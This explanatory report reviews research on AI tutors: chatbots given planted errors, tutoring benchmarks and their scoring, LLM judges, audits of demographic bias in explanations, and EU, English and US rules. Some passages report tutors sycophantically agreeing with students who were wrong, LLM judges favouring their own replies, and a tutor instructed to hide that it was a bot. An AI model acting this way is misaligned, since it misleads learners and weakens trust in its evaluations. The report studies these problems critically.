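Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could check its replies in an online textbook or with a search engine. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

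Participants had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

A chatbot's ordinary errors probably do less damage than the planted ones, because the researchers aimed each planted error at the topic of the practice problems, while real errors are scattered and many never affect an exercise. The study was also a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

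Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew, and beginners know too little for that to happen often. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. People who trusted it less caught more errors. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. The chatbot's errors lowered practice scores most among women and people who knew little about the subject.

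Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept. That conflicts with the results at Middlebury and Harvard, where students gained from using AI on unfamiliar topics. Both could be right, since the Harvard tutor had the lecturer's solutions. How much a chatbot helps or harms beginners may depend on how reliable its answers are.

A follow-up experiment in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two changes to a chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners catch errors of logic, but learners did not check other sources more often. Making the chatbot always sound unsure led learners to accept fewer wrong replies, but had mixed effects on learning. A warning on every reply doesn't help students tell which ones to doubt, so some may also ignore correct replies.

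Planted errors can also be used to teach students to check a chatbot's answers. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children wrote instructions for their own chatbots. If the instructions were vague, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it fluent but wrong. The planted errors stopped once the instructions were good enough. Children may conclude that clear instructions prevent errors, which is only partly true.

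### How benchmarks score teaching

The benchmark MRBench gives every model the same 192 mathematics tutoring conversations, in which a student has made a mistake. People or an LLM then score each reply by answering a list of questions about it. *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a contest to automate such scoring, uses four of these questions: whether the tutor noticed the mistake, whether it pointed to the right place, whether its guidance was correct and relevant, and whether the student could tell what to do next. Each is answered "yes", "to some extent" or "no". If a tutor replied "Not quite, try again" to the student who wrote 8x = 20, it would probably get "to some extent" for noticing the mistake and "no" for locating it.

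MRBench is now so easy that it can't separate the best models. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 already had a nearly perfect score on it.

*MathTutorBench* (February 2025) covers high school mathematics and scores open-ended replies with a model trained to rate guiding the student above giving away the answer. The models that were best at solving problems were not always the best at teaching, and scores fell in longer conversations, though none went beyond ten turns. The models tested are now well out of date.

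TutorBench, from the data company Scale AI, is harder and broader. It has 1,490 examples in six science and mathematics subjects, and more than half include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. Subject experts wrote between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria for each example. A response earns 5 points for meeting an essential criterion and 1 for a minor one, and loses 5 for a serious fault, such as giving away the answer when the student asked for a hint. Its score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

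Suppose a reply earns 5 points for identifying the mistake, 1 for a friendly tone and 1 for an example, and loses 5 for revealing the answer. A friendly reply that identifies the mistake but gives no example scores 6 out of 7, or 86 percent. If it also reveals the answer, it scores 1 out of 7, or 14 percent.

On Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark is first with 68.6 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro is second with 56.6. Most other recent models score between 50 and 56. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 53.0, lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 55.7. The leaderboard has no models from the second half of 2026.

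These scores are useful for ranking models, but the researchers kept only examples on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50 percent, so a score of 56 percent does not mean that a tutor fails nearly half the time in ordinary use. The 16 models they tested in 2025 did best at recognizing a student's correct and incorrect steps, passing about 53 percent of the criteria for that skill. They passed only 33 percent of the criteria that required examples or analogies.

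TutorBench also scores only a single reply, which penalizes tutors that teach through conversation. ChatGPT's study mode scored 46.9 percent, while ordinary GPT-5 scored 55.3 percent, partly because study mode often gave part of an explanation and then asked the student a question, which can be good teaching. But some of study mode's complete replies were also worse, and in one it told a student that an incorrect solution was solid.

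### Knowing when to help

A hint is good teaching only if the student needs one. For *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues asked experienced mathematics teachers to read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and mark moments when the student needed support or was ready for a challenge. They then had several LLMs take over the session at 520 of those moments, with another LLM playing the student.

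Each model did this twice, once with a short instruction to use its knowledge of good tutoring and once with a detailed explanation of when to help and when to challenge. The table shows the results for three of the models and for the original human tutors.

| Tutor | Challenged students who were ready (short → detailed instructions) | Avoided helping too much (short → detailed instructions) |
|---|---|---|
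| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% → 65% | 60% → 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
| Human tutors | 18% | 50% |

With the short instruction, the models mostly explained and asked leading questions. The detailed instruction described the scoring criteria, so the models improved partly by following directions. The human tutors' figures are probably lower than usual, because the teachers deliberately marked moments that tutors handled badly.

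### A chatbot against nine teaching assistants

Chen and colleagues compared feedback from OpenAI's o1, now an old model, with feedback from nine teaching assistants in an introductory programming course. Students had described in plain English what a piece of code does. The researchers chose 90 answers, and o1 commented on all of them while each assistant commented on 30. Three researchers then scored the comments without knowing who had written them, giving up to two points for each of five qualities:

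- recognizing what the student got right
- identifying a mistake
- giving useful guidance
- not revealing the answer
- sounding like natural conversation

The o1 comments averaged 8.5 out of 10, and the assistants' averaged 7.9. Two assistants did better than o1, and the best averaged 9.6, but the weakest assistant averaged 6.0. About 79 percent of o1's comments scored 8 or more, compared with 62 percent of the assistants'.

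Longer comments tended to score higher, and o1 wrote about 61 words where most human assistants wrote 20 to 40. But the assistant who wrote the most still scored below o1. The assistants also had no time limit, so their everyday feedback may be worse. In practice, the course had too few staff to comment on these answers. Students were told only whether they were right and shown sample answers, so o1's comments would replace almost no existing feedback.

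### How far to trust an LLM judge

Most of these studies used an LLM judge, a model that scores replies against written criteria. When the criteria are specific, the judges' scores agree with people's about as well as people's scores agree with each other. On TutorBench, the judge agreed with experts 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent agreement among the experts. In the EduWild study, the labels from the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, very closely matched those two researchers settled on, though the comparison covered only 45 conversations.

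AI judges do worse when a reply is both polite and evasive. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged the replies in the sycophancy study, and Claude flagged 634 while GPT-5.2 flagged 120. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 cases where the two judges disagreed and found that the tutor had given way in 520. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, but it also missed nearly all of Claude's failures, so it seems to have been lenient in general and not just toward itself.

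AI judges can also favour their own work. When o1 scored the programming feedback, it rated its own comments higher than the three researchers did and the teaching assistants' comments lower. The researchers gave the same scores as one another about 79 percent of the time, and o1 matched them about 69 percent of the time.

In the study of teachable moments, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the judge and one of the tutors. Its judgments of support roughly matched the teachers', but it missed 45 percent of the cases in which they said a tutor had challenged the student, so the models may have challenged students more often than the table shows.

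### Do high scores predict learning?

Nobody knows yet whether tutors that give better explanations also teach more, because researchers rarely measure both explanation quality and learning. Zhang and colleagues say they have not tested whether higher-scoring tutors produce more learning, and MathTutorBench states that it is not meant to replace studies of learning. In the fencing experiment by Asher and colleagues, explanations that fitted the student's own mistake worked no better than generic ones.

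Several randomized trials that Chen and colleagues review also found that students liked feedback that did not help them later. In one, 459 tenth-graders wrote English essays and then revised them, some with comments from GPT-3.5 and others with only an instruction to revise. Students who got comments found them much more useful than the others found the instruction, and improved their essays by 0.19 SD more. On a new essay, they scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In another trial, 81 percent of programming students who got GPT-4o's explanations of error messages rated them very or extremely useful. On a later test without the explanations, this group finished faster than other students but scored no higher.

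A trial with 269 trainee teachers was more encouraging. Those who got comments from GPT-4 on their own answers justified their decisions on a new case slightly better than those who all read the same expert explanation. However, their decisions were no more accurate.

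## Do explanations change with who the student appears to be?

Explanations change when researchers tell a chatbot about the student's background. Given the same question, most of the models they have tested write simpler text for a student described as poor, disabled or schooled in Hindi than for one described as rich, able-bodied or schooled in English. The gap is usually less than one school grade of reading difficulty for income or disability alone, but it can exceed two grades when several labels are combined.

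It is much less clear that simpler explanations harm learning, or that students who never mention their background receive them. In an OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed real ChatGPT messages with only the user's name changed and found no significant difference in reply quality.

### How a chatbot learns about a student

Anything in a conversation that suggests a student's background is a demographic cue. Some students supply one by mentioning that their family has just moved to the country or that they have dyslexia. Eloundou and colleagues describe how ChatGPT's Memory feature stores a name that a user mentions in passing and uses it in later chats. Another chatbot, Pi, asks every user for a first name.

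Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) point out in *Marked Pedagogies* that education companies now have databases linking grades, attendance and disciplinary records to race, gender and family income. A developer can put a student's record from these databases in the system prompt to personalize a tutor.

Students also give cues without meaning to, since spelling mistakes, slang and dialect can all suggest where they come from. Earlier studies found that models could guess a person's background from a name, a school's postcode or an essay. When a guess is wrong, the student gets an explanation adapted to someone from a different background.

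### Changing one cue at a time

An audit can test whether a chatbot treats rich and poor students differently by sending it the same question several times and changing only the cue about the student's income. One version might begin "You are teaching a low-income student" and the other "You are teaching a high-income student". If the replies differ consistently, the cue must be the reason. Comparing real students' chats would not be enough, because rich and poor students may ask different questions.

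A single pair of replies proves little, since a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. It suggested teaching projects in some replies and engineering projects in others, in proportions that depended on the user's name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared. Audits therefore need hundreds or thousands of questions.

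### Scoring the reading level

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, which tested nine models, mainly GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, using 27 labels for a student's race, sex, disability, religion, national origin or income. In one task, the model chose an explanation to suit the student from several ready-made ones, ranging from easy to hard. In the other, it wrote its own explanation of one of 207 topics, from economics to plumbing.

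To score the written explanations, the researchers averaged three readability formulas that convert a text into an American school grade. The best known, the Flesch-Kincaid formula, is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Two explanations of the same last steps in solving 3x + 5 = 20 can get very different reading grades. "Subtract five from both sides, then divide by three" has 9 words and 11 syllables, for a grade of about 2. "Subtracting five from both sides of the equation isolates the unknown term, leaving an expression to divide by three" has 19 words and 30 syllables, for a grade of about 10. The other two formulas, Gunning Fog and Coleman-Liau, also use sentence length but count long words or letters instead of syllables.

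The largest differences were by income and disability, and the smallest were by sex and race. When writing their own explanations, all three main models used simpler language for low-income and disabled students. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with apples and oranges, but assumed a high-income student might be involved in international business. Models also often answered a "Hispanic" student in Spanish, although the instructions were in English.

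The results of the choosing task were less consistent. GPT-4o chose harder texts for physically disabled and neurodivergent students than for others, the opposite of the stereotype. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose in more than 90 percent of cases when the student was Black or Native American, compared with fewer than 20 percent for every other group.

Weissburg and colleagues divided each score by the spread of scores within its category. This lets them rank the categories but hides the size of the gaps, because a category where scores barely differ can look as unequal as one where they differ by several grades.

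### Whole profiles from India and the United States

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave models a full student profile instead of a single label. Every profile included income, gender, disability, location and type of college. Indian profiles added caste, school board and the language in which the student was taught, while American profiles added race and type of school. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B with 100 profiles per country, using competition mathematics and questions from India's engineering entrance exam.

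Income made a significant difference in all four models. On the entrance exam questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. On the Flesch-Kincaid formula alone, that 0.43-grade gap equals about one extra word per sentence. The gap was 0.61 grades for American profiles. Across all models and tasks, income effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 SD, and the largest occurred when models chose explanations rather than wrote them.

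Most models also wrote simpler text for disabled students. With GPT-4o-mini, the difference was 0.76 grade levels for American profiles. For Indian profiles, GPT-OSS 20B instead wrote slightly more complex explanations for disabled students. Students at community colleges and historically Black colleges also got simpler text than students at Ivy League universities.

In India, three of the four models wrote simpler explanations for students schooled in Hindi or a regional language. On the mathematics problems, every explanation in the top tenth by reading level was for a student schooled in English. Gupta and colleagues call the effect of schooling language the largest single effect in India, although at 0.14 to 0.26 SD it is smaller than many of the income effects. Every prompt was in English and contained no test results, so nothing in the prompts showed how well these students read English.

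After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, most differences by caste, race and gender were not significant. One exception was that GPT-4o wrote simpler mathematics explanations for one group of Hispanic profiles than for white ones.

The gaps grew when disadvantages combined. High-income students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most selective engineering colleges, got explanations 1.15 grades more complex than low-income students at state colleges. The gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grades, but that is the top of a range, so the typical student in the audit saw a much smaller difference. The paper reports an even larger gap, 2.62 to 2.64 grades, between English-medium and Hindi- or regional-medium students within the IITs.

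Gupta and colleagues argue that the combined effect of several disadvantages is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Part of their evidence is that reading levels varied more as they added gender, income and caste to the profiles one at a time, but this would also happen if each label lowered the reading level by a fixed amount. Their better evidence is that the effect of disability depended on caste, ranging from 0.54 grades in one caste group to 1.06 in another, though each group is a small part of a sample of 100 profiles.

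### Scoring the tutoring

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) measured whether tutors give hints, notice mistakes or give the answer away in whole conversations, which reading level doesn't show. Five AI tutors taught a simulated student, always played by Llama 3.1 8B and instructed to act as a struggling, unmotivated pupil who often asks for the answer. The questions were 907 grade 9 mathematics problems and up to 500 grade 8 problems each in physics and chemistry.

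Each tutor had instructions to guide the student without giving the answer away, plus one sentence of background, such as "This is a Grade 9 immigrant student taking a math class." There were nine versions of that sentence:

- female or male
- native-born or immigrant
- first language English or another language
- low-income, middle-class or high-income family

The student's own instructions never changed, so any consistent difference came from the tutor. An LLM judge then checked whether each tutor reply recognized a mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student something to do, and corrected the student gently. Its ratings closely matched those of three human raters on a sample of 180 replies.

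To compare two groups, the researchers paired conversations about the same question and calculated a rank-biserial correlation, r. The table shows how this works with five invented questions. Each percentage is the share of the tutor's replies that broke the problem into steps.

| Question | First language English | Another first language | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | +30 | 3 |
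| 2 | 60% | 70% | −10 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 55% | +20 | 2 |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | −40 | 4 |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | +50 | 5 |

W+ is the sum of the ranks for questions where the first group got more help, 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. W− is the same sum for the second group, 1 + 4 = 5. The effect size is r = (W+ − W−)/(W+ + W−) = (10 − 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.33. An r of 0 means the advantages balance out, and an r of 1 or −1 means the same group had the advantage on every question. Zhao and colleagues required at least 15 pairs and treated an r of 0.10 or more, in either direction, as large enough to matter.

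The size of r shows how consistently a tutor favours one group, but not by how much. If every difference in the table were a tenth as large, r would still be 0.33.

### More capable tutors were not fairer

Llama 3.1 8B, the simplest of the five tutors, treated students most evenly in the main test. Its average r exceeded 0.10 in only one of twelve combinations of subject and background, compared with seven for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size. The two most capable tutors, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 70B, also had wide gaps.

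TutorRL-7B is a version of Qwen retrained for tutoring. The retraining narrowed some gaps and widened others. In physics, the average r for gentle correction fell from 0.294 to 0.163, but the r for recognizing mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212. Gaps by first language widened in all three subjects.

The biggest gaps were by language and immigration, mostly in physics. For DeepSeek-R1, r averaged 0.281 between students whose first language was English and those with another first language, which means that one group had about 64 percent of the total rank and the other 36 percent. Gaps by gender and income were smaller.

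These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they do not show whether immigrants got more help or less. Ignoring direction also means that chance pushes the averages up. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 questions in physics and 150 in chemistry, because of its cost. With 150 pairs, r for a single quality would be about 0.08 away from zero on average even if background made no difference, and further away if many pairs were ties. Average values just above 0.10 are therefore weak evidence, though the largest gaps are harder to explain by chance.

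*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the choosing task of Weissburg and colleagues with eight models and also found no clear pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fairest, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.87, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.43 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.25. An even smaller Llama scored 0.20, so small models are not reliably fairer either. A weak model may also look fair because the description of the student has little effect on its choices.

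### Why the two 2026 audits rank income differently

Income was the most consistent influence in the audit by Gupta and colleagues but a minor one in the audit by Zhao and colleagues. Both results can be right because the audits measured different things. If a tutor used shorter words for a low-income student but gave the same hints and caught the same mistakes, only the first audit would record a gap.

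The models also had different tasks. In the first audit, they adapted an explanation to a detailed profile that contained no grades or test scores, so income was one of the few clues to how advanced the student might be. In the second, the tutor knew the student's grade and had firm instructions to teach through questions, which left less room for guessing.

The audits agree more on language than their headlines suggest, because medium of instruction in India is partly a language cue and had a clear effect there. The first audit did not include immigrants, so it cannot confirm the other large gap. The audits also had few models in common, and a difference measured in standard deviations cannot be compared directly with an r.

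### Feedback on real essays

Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama models to comment on 600 real essays by American eighth-graders. The requests for each essay differed only in a sentence about the writer. The essays discussed either whether a school should require community service or whether aliens made a landform on Mars that looks like a face.

Essays labelled as the work of English learners got more comments on spelling and verb forms, and fewer on evidence and argument. "Hispanic" students also got more corrections of their English, although the essays were the same. "Black" students got more praise and more suggestions about personal experience and social change, while "White" students got more criticism of their arguments. The models praised and encouraged "unmotivated" students and gave "motivated" ones more precise advice. Similarly, human teachers are known to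 sometimes hold back criticism from minority students.

For each label, the researchers listed the 20 words that most set its comments apart, then counted how often they appeared. The share of such words rose from 1.0 to 2.9 percent with the label "Black" and from 4.9 to 8.7 percent with the label for English learners. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had picked the words for being common in those comments, so the counts are less convincing than the examples.

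Stated labels had larger and more consistent effects than names such as Lakisha or Juan, or than the writers' real backgrounds, which the models could only have guessed from the essays. The effects of stated labels were often about ten times larger.

### Chatbots that people already use

The OpenAI study is the closest thing to an audit of real students' chats, though its messages came from ChatGPT users in general. Eloundou and colleagues replayed the first message of each chat to six OpenAI models, using names that suggested different genders or races, and had an LLM compare the replies. The gender or race suggested by the name made no significant difference to accuracy or clarity. Replies reinforced a harmful gender stereotype in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, where it exceeded 2 percent for GPT-3.5.

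This result is reassuring about names, but a name is a weak cue. Because the replayed messages kept the same spelling, grammar and topic, the study could not detect whether ChatGPT treats people differently based on how they write. It looked only at first messages, but tutoring gaps may build up over a conversation. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Names had more influence in the tutoring audit. When Zhao and colleagues gave the tutor only a name, the average gap in physics was about 0.14, roughly twice as large as in mathematics or chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the smallest gap when the background was stated, had a gap of 0.205. But the audit used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so part of the gap may be due to those particular names and not to gender or ethnicity.

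Carnegie Learning, the company behind Cognitive Tutor, has a newer AI tutor called LiveHint AI that gives step-by-step help with its mathematics materials. Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, audited the tutor using simulated students. The company's director of AI engineering summarizes the results in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025).

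The researchers changed a standard message by adding "I am Spanish", switching from American to Indian English, or putting in typos and slang. The models that could run the tutor differed in how they responded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than others to switch to Spanish when the message included "I am Spanish". It also explained more and used simpler language when a message contained typos or slang. A student typing quickly on a phone might therefore get an easier explanation than a careful typist with the same gap in knowledge. The summary gives no figures, so it is unclear how often these responses occurred.

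### Does a different explanation do harm?

None of these audits measured whether anyone learned less. Simpler text can help. Google suspected that weaker students in Sierra Leone were held back partly by poor reading. For a student who has just started learning English, a grade 8 explanation of a circuit may well be better than a grade 13 one. Gupta and colleagues accept this and don't claim that any particular level is best. They object that the model infers the student's reading ability from identity, without evidence.

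That objection is stronger for some cues than for others. First language is weak evidence of how easily a student reads English, but family income doesn't indicate whether a particular student at a selective college can follow a derivation. An explanation that is too easy can also waste the student's time and leave out the harder ideas, and a student who never sees the other version has no sign that anything is missing.

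Readability scores alone can't show how explanations differ because they don't measure content. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, Qwen explained a question about a lamp and a capacitor to two students. The explanation for a rich student at an IIT scored above grade 18, while the one for a poor, disabled student at a state college scored 8.4. The first reached the correct phase angle of 60 degrees, but the second spent so many words on definitions that it hit the length limit before reaching the answer.

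That was a real disadvantage, but it came from the answer being unfinished, which the readability formulas do not measure. Both versions also would have taught a student the same wrong method. They subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor, but the lamp and capacitor voltages in such a circuit do not simply add, and the correct figure is about 173 volts.

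The profiles are another reason for caution, because students rarely state their family's income when asking about algebra, let alone their caste, school board and disability together. Audits with stated labels are most relevant to tutors that receive a school's records, and less relevant to a student who pastes a problem into ChatGPT. Simulated students may also behave differently from real ones, who might ask for a harder explanation or stop reading.

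Most of the models are now old or small. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison, though of advice and not explanations. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.5 Flash, played a school counsellor and answered multiple-choice questions about 900 descriptions of students. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with a significant difference for only one of 14 groups. Grok favoured affluent students most strongly. Newer models may therefore be fairer, though not all of them are.

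### What might make explanations fairer

The simplest remedy is for schools to leave students' race, income and disability out of the system prompt. Stated labels had much larger effects on essay feedback than names or the writers' real backgrounds, so this should remove most of the difference that Tan and colleagues found, though not all of it. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on LLMs in education, warns that writing patterns can carry bias even when nobody states a student's background.

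Some background is useful, however, because a tutor that has not been told a student has dyslexia cannot allow for it. Students may do better to state the need than the label, since a request for short sentences specifies what to change and "learning disability" leaves that open. In the essay study, that label led models to simplify their vocabulary and to suggest shorter, easier sentences for the student's own writing, which no one had asked for.

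Another remedy is to give the model evidence of what the student can do. In tests by Adamczyk and colleagues, when the description said only that a student was being considered for a decision, the models rated a low-income student's prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale than those of a student with no label, and an affluent student's 0.39 points higher. Across all groups, the average bias was 0.19 points with such vague descriptions and 0.07 with grades and attendance figures. DeepSeek Reasoner, however, was just as biased when given average grades.

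This supports adapting to demonstrated skill, but it matters how the model is told about that skill. When Tan and colleagues told models that a student "does not meet academic standards", the comments on the same essay became shorter, more disapproving and more focused on spelling. A general verdict on a student seems to affect models much as any other label does. A record of which steps the student got wrong in the last ten equations would leave the model with less to infer.

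Models that estimate students' skills can be unfair too. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested these knowledge tracing models on data from real students, including users of Eedi's platform. How well the models predicted answers differed between children who did and did not qualify for free school meals, and the gap was five times larger for the skill where it was widest than overall. The most accurate model had the largest bias. Two standard fixes, giving some students' data more weight and training the model to ignore group differences, did little. Family income data were missing for 71 percent of Eedi students, so part of any gap would stay hidden.

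Telling a chatbot to treat everyone alike is the easiest fix, but there is little evidence that it works. In the first audit, some models generated an objection to choosing an explanation based on a student's background, then chose one anyway. Weissburg and colleagues found that these objections made no significant difference to the overall bias.

Changing the model's training has done more, at least to reduce stereotyping linked to names. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI compared the company's models before and after the final stage of training, which rewards replies that people prefer, and found 3 to 12 times less of this stereotyping afterwards. The mixed results for TutorRL suggest that a developer who retrains a model for teaching has to measure the gaps again.

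Tutors could also let students choose the explanation they get. Carnegie Learning's engineering director suggests letting students pick their language instead of switching it automatically, and Gupta and colleagues want tutors to offer explanations at several levels of difficulty. A student who got a simple explanation could ask for a harder one. But students may pick the easy explanation because it takes less effort, much as the chess players took the easier option by pressing the tip button.

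## What should be checked before and after students get an AI tutor, and who requires it?

Before students get an AI tutor, a school should test how accurate it is on the school's own lessons, how well it teaches, how it treats different students and how it responds to a child in distress. The school should then run a pilot that ends with a test students take without help. After launch, it should monitor how students use the tutor and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

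Few of these checks are compulsory. England has the most detailed standards, but suppliers largely judge for themselves whether they comply. The EU's rules for high-risk AI start in December 2027 and will probably not cover most tutors. US federal law deals mainly with children's data.

### The rules in December 2026

| | EU (AI Act) | England (product safety standards) | United States (federal law) |
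|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, in ways that cause serious harm | Filters must work throughout a conversation, in several languages and despite misspellings | Schools with subsidized internet must block obscene images, but no rule covers a chatbot's text |
| Children's data | Left to the EU's general data protection law | No training on students' data without a lawful basis | Limits on sharing school records, and parental consent for children under 13 |
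| Emotional dependence | No specific rule | Time limits, no human-like personas, alerts to school staff | No specific rule |
| Answer-giving | No rule | Hints first, and a full solution only after a real attempt | No rule |
| Who checks | The supplier, then national authorities | The supplier | Department of Education (school records) and Federal Trade Commission (children's data) |

### Whether the EU's high-risk list covers tutors

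The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on suppliers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet requirements for accuracy. Its list of high-risk uses includes four in education: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, judging which level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests.

The EU AI Act's high-risk entry on learning outcomes, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes outcomes used to "steer the learning process". This seems to cover the many AI tutors that assess students to decide what the tutor should do next. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the entry to assessments that count toward a final grade or a decision about the student's path. Under that reading, tutors that give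 feedback and software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises are not high-risk. A chatbot that students choose to use on their own is also not high-risk, unless it leads to a recognized certificate.

The same tutor can still be high-risk or not, depending on how teachers use it. One of the Commission's examples is a learning assistant that writes a report on each student at the end of a unit. The assistant is high-risk if teachers use those reports to decide grades, but probably not if they only use them to plan the next lesson. A school should therefore get the supplier to state in writing how it intends such reports to be used.

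A tutor that holds back the next topic until a student has mastered the current one is harder to classify. The draft guidelines exempt software that adjusts difficulty but treat a system as high-risk if it determines which course or training module a student should take next. The algorithm in Taipei that chose each practice problem within a module would probably be exempt, but one that controlled when a student could leave the module might not be.

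Suppliers of systems on the list can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles students. A grading tool that builds a profile of each student's abilities could not qualify.

The guidelines are not final. The consultation ran until July 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year, according to a vendor's blog post, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

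The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start of the high-risk rules for education to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had come out by then. Systems already on sale before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a tutor would count as a significant change.

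When the rules apply, suppliers of education systems will assess their own systems, without an outside body, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 43*. National authorities can act afterwards. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and people affected by a system can complain to the authority.

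The European Commission's *AI Act* has banned emotion recognition in education institutions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to every AI tutor, so a tutor that watched a student's face through a webcam to judge whether they were bored would break the law.

### England's product safety standards

England regulates how AI tutors teach as well as how safe they are. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out standards, updated on January 19, 2026, for AI products used in schools and colleges. In the department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister linked the update to well-known cases that raised fears about chatbots and self-harm, and to the worry that AI could replace the thinking that helps children develop.

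By default, a tutor should give hints or partial steps, ask students what they understand, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Students should need a teacher's approval, or at least face some obstacle, before switching to a mode that gives answers more freely. The product should also report to teachers how often each student asks it to do their work.

Under the rules on emotional dependence, tutors should avoid phrases such as "I think", as well as names and avatars that suggest a person, except in short role-plays with a teaching purpose. They should remind students that AI can't replace human relationships. They should end a session at a time limit that only staff can lift, and warn the school's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection, if a student seems to be forming an attachment. They should also detect signs of distress, including mentions of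 self-harm, sudden use at night and repeated refusal to end a session.

Suppliers need a lawful basis to use students' personal data for commercial purposes, including training a model. Students also own the copyright in what they write, so a supplier that wants to train on a 14-year-old's essays needs permission from a parent or guardian.

Several tutors tested in earlier trials would have trouble meeting these standards. Goblins can appear as a cartoon of the student's own teacher. LearnLM was instructed to hide that it was a bot during the first Eedi trial, and the standards now tell suppliers not to mislead users. The standards also rule out flattery and sycophancy, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes gave in to students who were wrong.

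The standards on answer-giving protect students' practice, but they allow worked examples by default only in specific cases, such as reviewing what students already know. This may be too strict for beginners, who can gain from full explanations, as students at Middlebury did.

The Department for Education makes suppliers responsible for assurance, and its standards do not provide for outside inspection before a product reaches a classroom. Some of the laws behind the standards do have regulators, including the Online Safety Act and data protection law. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026), a commentator who worked on a consultation with students suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new standards. AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* describes a project by the department and the University of Oxford to collect examples of compliance.

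A school may also get an AI tool without deciding to buy one, because suppliers add AI features to software it already has. The minister Olivia Bailey answered an April 2026 parliamentary question about whether schools and parents must know about such features and agree to them before primary pupils can use them (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). She said that any use of AI by pupils needs careful assessment, and pointed to the standards.

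### American privacy law

US federal law has no standards specifically for AI tutors, but the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 limits what schools can disclose from students' records. A school can usually share records with a tutoring company without asking parents if the company does work the school would otherwise do itself, uses the records only for that purpose, and handles them under the school's direct control. The Department of Education can withhold federal money from schools that break the law, but parents can't sue under it.

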